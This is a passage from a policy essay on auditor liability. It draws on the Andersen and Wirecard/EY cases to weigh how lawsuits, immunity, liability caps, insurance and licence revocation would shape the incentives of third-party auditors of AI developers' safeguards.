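Chaney and Philipich could not show that share prices fell further for Andersen clients that paid it more for consulting. They should have fallen further if investors had lost faith in Andersen because its consulting income made it reluctant to challenge clients.

Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, dispute the main result. Oil prices fell sharply in the same few days, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from the other large firms' clients. Nelson and colleagues found that these two facts together explained why Andersen's clients did worse than other firms' clients, and why its Houston clients did worst. They also found little sign of a reputation effect around two other Enron-related events.

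Shares in Andersen's clients fell on the news of its indictment in March 2002, according to *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* (Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou, 2006). The fall may not mean that investors doubted Andersen's audits, because its clients now had to replace their auditor in a hurry, which would have been expensive even if Andersen's work for them had been excellent.

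The share-price evidence for reputation is therefore weak. Andersen did lose its clients, but a conviction was going to end its public-company audits anyway, so its collapse is poor evidence of what reputation alone can do. A company can also keep a tarnished auditor and find ways to compensate for it, a choice discussed in CUHK Business School's *Why do clients stay with embroiled audit firms?*

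### What Wirecard cost EY

The Independent reported that Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020 after €1.9 billion went missing. The money made up about a quarter of its balance sheet and had probably never existed. Its auditor, EY, had approved Wirecard's accounts for years until the summer of 2020, when it refused to approve those for 2019.

Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018. According to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*, it fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new clients "of public interest", which include listed companies. EY could keep its existing clients. Its German revenue in 2025 was €2,656.6 million, according to Lünendonk (2026), so the fine was equal to less than two hours of revenue.

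The loss of business hurt EY more. Gulf News relayed reports that EY had lost several audit clients and planned to cut 40 partners and 380 staff in Germany. The University of Hamburg's *Market structure of the German auditing market* found that KPMG later overtook EY for the first time in eleven years, mainly because EY's income from non-audit work had fallen.

EY nevertheless remains one of Germany's four largest audit firms, and its 2025 revenue was less than 2% below that of Deloitte and KPMG, which tied for second. The asset manager DWS chose EY as its auditor for 2026 while suing it over Wirecard, according to FinTelegram's *DWS Picks EY as Auditor*. Deutsche Bank and Volkswagen also proposed to reappoint EY in 2026. Investor advocates objected in a press release (EQS News, *2026 annual shareholders meeting season*, 2026) and accused EY of refusing a court's request to seek settlements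 with the victims. But a large company that rejects EY has at most three other firms of that size to choose from.

The lawsuits could still cost EY far more than the regulator did. About 50,000 shareholders have claimed roughly €8.5 billion from Wirecard's bankrupt estate, which holds only about €650 million (Fiedler, 2025, *BGH*). Germany's top civil court ruled in November 2025 that the shareholders could not claim as ordinary creditors, which makes EY the obvious target because it is solvent.

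But suing EY has been slow. German law lets one model case settle questions common to thousands of investors, but in October 2026 the top court kept claims against EY out of the Wirecard case. Knauth (2026) explains that the model case covers false information given to the market, and that Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts. The lower court had ruled that it made no difference whether investors accused EY of wrongdoing or of helping someone else commit it (Gesetze Bayern, 2025).

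Shareholders can still sue EY for breaching its duties as an auditor, but they can't do it through this model case. At least one lender is pursuing its own claim. The top court ruled that a lower court should not have made that lender wait for the model case, according to the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026). More than six years after Wirecard collapsed, how much EY will pay is still unknown. The verdict in the criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive and two others is due on 14 January 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *WDH/Wirecard* (2026).

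Even after one of the worst audit failures in recent European history, a large firm has so far kept its place in the market, though it has lost some clients, staff and growth. A small AI auditor would have fewer resources to survive such a failure. But if only three auditors could do the work, a developer might still stay with one that had failed badly.

### Harms that never appear or cost too much

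Wirecard's accounts were false for at least five years, but the fraud was always likely to come out, because a company that reports money it doesn't have eventually needs that money to pay somebody. An AI developer with a dangerously weak safeguard may never face an event that exposes the weakness.

Suppose an auditor approves a safeguard without testing it, and the weakness has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that nothing happens in ten years is:

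0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99%

The auditor would almost certainly have a decade of clean results to show new clients. Its reputation might even be better than a stricter rival's, since developers would know it as quick and cheap.

If the catastrophe does happen, the auditor can lose only what it has. If its assets and insurance total $100 million, its maximum loss is the same for a $1 billion harm as for a $100 billion one.

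This matters when the auditor decides how hard to look. For example, an extra test might cost $500,000 and lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. The table assumes that courts always hold the auditor responsible for the whole harm, though real courts are far less strict.

| Size of the harm | Most the auditor can pay | Share of the harm paid | Value of the test to society | Value of the test to the auditor |
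|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $1 billion | $100 million | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 |
| $100 billion | $100 million | 0.1% | $100 million | $100,000 |

The test is clearly worth doing for the two larger harms, but the threat of a lawsuit never gives the auditor enough reason to pay for it. Delay weakens the threat further, because at a discount rate of 8%, $100 million owed in seven years is worth about $58 million today. Victims would also have to prove that a proper audit would have prevented the harm, and a developer that had ignored earlier recommendations might well have ignored new ones too.

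A larger auditor would have more at stake, but even a Big Four firm could not pay for a $100 billion catastrophe. A better answer is to punish the skipped test itself, whether or not anybody gets hurt. If inspectors had a 20% chance of noticing, a fairly small fine would cancel out the saving:

20% × $2.5 million = $500,000

An auditor with $100 million could pay the fine and stay in business, so a regulator would have less reason to hesitate to impose it. The fine would also come within a year or two of the bad audit, when the people responsible would probably still work there.

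### How far to protect AI auditors from lawsuits

The shortage of auditors is the main argument for shielding them from lawsuits. A single unforeseeable disaster might bankrupt a specialist firm, and fear of this could lead it to turn down the developers whose safeguards most need checking. A large accounting firm has even more to lose and can make money from other work. Fear of lawsuits can also make reports less useful. The firms that audited online platforms in Europe refused to vouch for the algorithms, and an AI auditor worried about being sued could do the same.

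The argument against protecting auditors from liability is that it removes one of the few things a lenient auditor has to fear. The loss of deterrence depends on how much the auditor could pay. Immunity sacrifices little deterrence for a specialist with $100 million, which could not cover a $100 billion harm anyway, but much more for a firm that could pay several billion.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give licensed IVOs almost complete immunity. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused catastrophic harm, nobody could sue the IVO unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. Victims would have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil courts normally apply. An IVO that had followed the act and the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

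This immunity goes too far. Suppose an IVO knowingly approves a broken safeguard, and the model then carries out a cyberattack that destroys $20 billion of property but injures nobody. The property's owners could not sue the IVO even if they could prove that it had lied. If the IVO had only forgotten to test the safeguard, even people injured in an attack could not sue it. The immunity also seems to begin at the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, so an IVO might face lawsuits over a $900 million cyberattack but not over a $1.1 billion one.

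Injured people would also struggle to get evidence. They could not demand the IVO's files until it had the chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court had ruled on any such request. Before that, they would have a redacted public report, and the bill exempts the copies held by the Commerce Department from freedom-of-information requests. The bill forbids IVOs from making knowing misrepresentations, but its enforcement rules for these assessments set fines only for developers, so an IVO would mostly have to worry about losing its licence.

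Auditors doing the bill's simpler compliance audits would get no immunity, although they would face the same shortage of staff and insurance.

### Safe harbours with conditions

Brundage and colleagues propose narrower safe harbours, which would protect good-faith auditing only if the auditor follows established best practices, and would avoid "a liability gap". They would cover an auditor that missed something despite careful work, but not one that skipped the work. This would give a careless auditor a reason to improve, which the FRONTIER Act's immunity largely fails to do.

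AI auditing has few established practices. If auditors write those practices themselves, they can make the conditions for legal protection easy to meet, and a court may then treat a completed checklist as proof of a good audit. Until better standards exist, the law could use conditions that a court can check without judging the model's safety. The auditor should have to show that it kept its evidence, ran the tests it said it had run, reported what it found and disclosed its ties to the developer. A reckless or dishonest auditor should lose the protection regardless of its paperwork.

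The law should also stop developers from promising to cover their auditors' damages. The SEC does not consider an auditor independent if its client has agreed to cover the cost of the auditor's own negligence. An AI developer could easily afford such a promise, and the auditor would then have even less reason to be careful.

### Caps and compulsory insurance

Germany has long capped what an auditor can owe for negligence in one audit. After the Wirecard scandal, it raised the cap for audits of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. A cap makes the risk predictable, so insurers can price it and large firms may be more willing to enter the market.

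But a cap protects the largest auditors most, and they need it least. A $100 million cap would not change the maximum loss for an auditor with $100 million to lose, but it would cut the maximum loss for one with $5 billion to lose by 98%. A cap should therefore cover only honest mistakes, as Germany's now does for listed companies, and it could rise with the auditor's size.

Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that victims got something. Insurers would also have a reason to examine how auditors worked and charge careless ones more. The premium need not be prohibitive. At 2% a year, $100 million of cover would cost $2 million, a tenth of the income of an auditor that did two $10 million audits a year. That rate is a guess, because insurers have no record of AI audit failures on which to base a price. Some may refuse to sell the cover at all, and if they did, compulsory insurance would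 keep small auditors out of the market.

Insurance also leaves the auditor with less of its own money at risk. If an insurer paid $80 million of the $100 million in the example, the auditor would lose only $20 million, and the extra test would be worth $20,000 to it instead of $100,000. The insurer would have to restore the lost incentive by demanding the test or raising the premium.

### Taking away the licence

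An auditor that loses its licence loses the future income from that work, however large or small the harm, and a regulator can revoke the licence before any harm occurs. This threat is strongest against specialists, which may have no other business. An accounting firm could lose its AI licence with little effect on its total income, but it has more to lose in court. A law would therefore need both the threat of losing a licence, to deter small specialists, and the threat of lawsuits, to deter large firms.

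However, a regulator may not dare to revoke a licence when there are so few auditors. Germany's ban on new clients was a compromise, since EY lost business but no company was forced to change auditor. Such a ban would work less well in AI, where an auditor with two large clients might not be looking for a third. The regulator could instead make that auditor give up one client when another auditor was able to take it on.

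Closing an auditor may also punish the wrong people. Competitors would probably hire its staff to handle the extra clients, and the person who approved the bad audit could soon be signing reports again. The law could let a regulator bar that person from signing reports for several years without closing the whole organisation.
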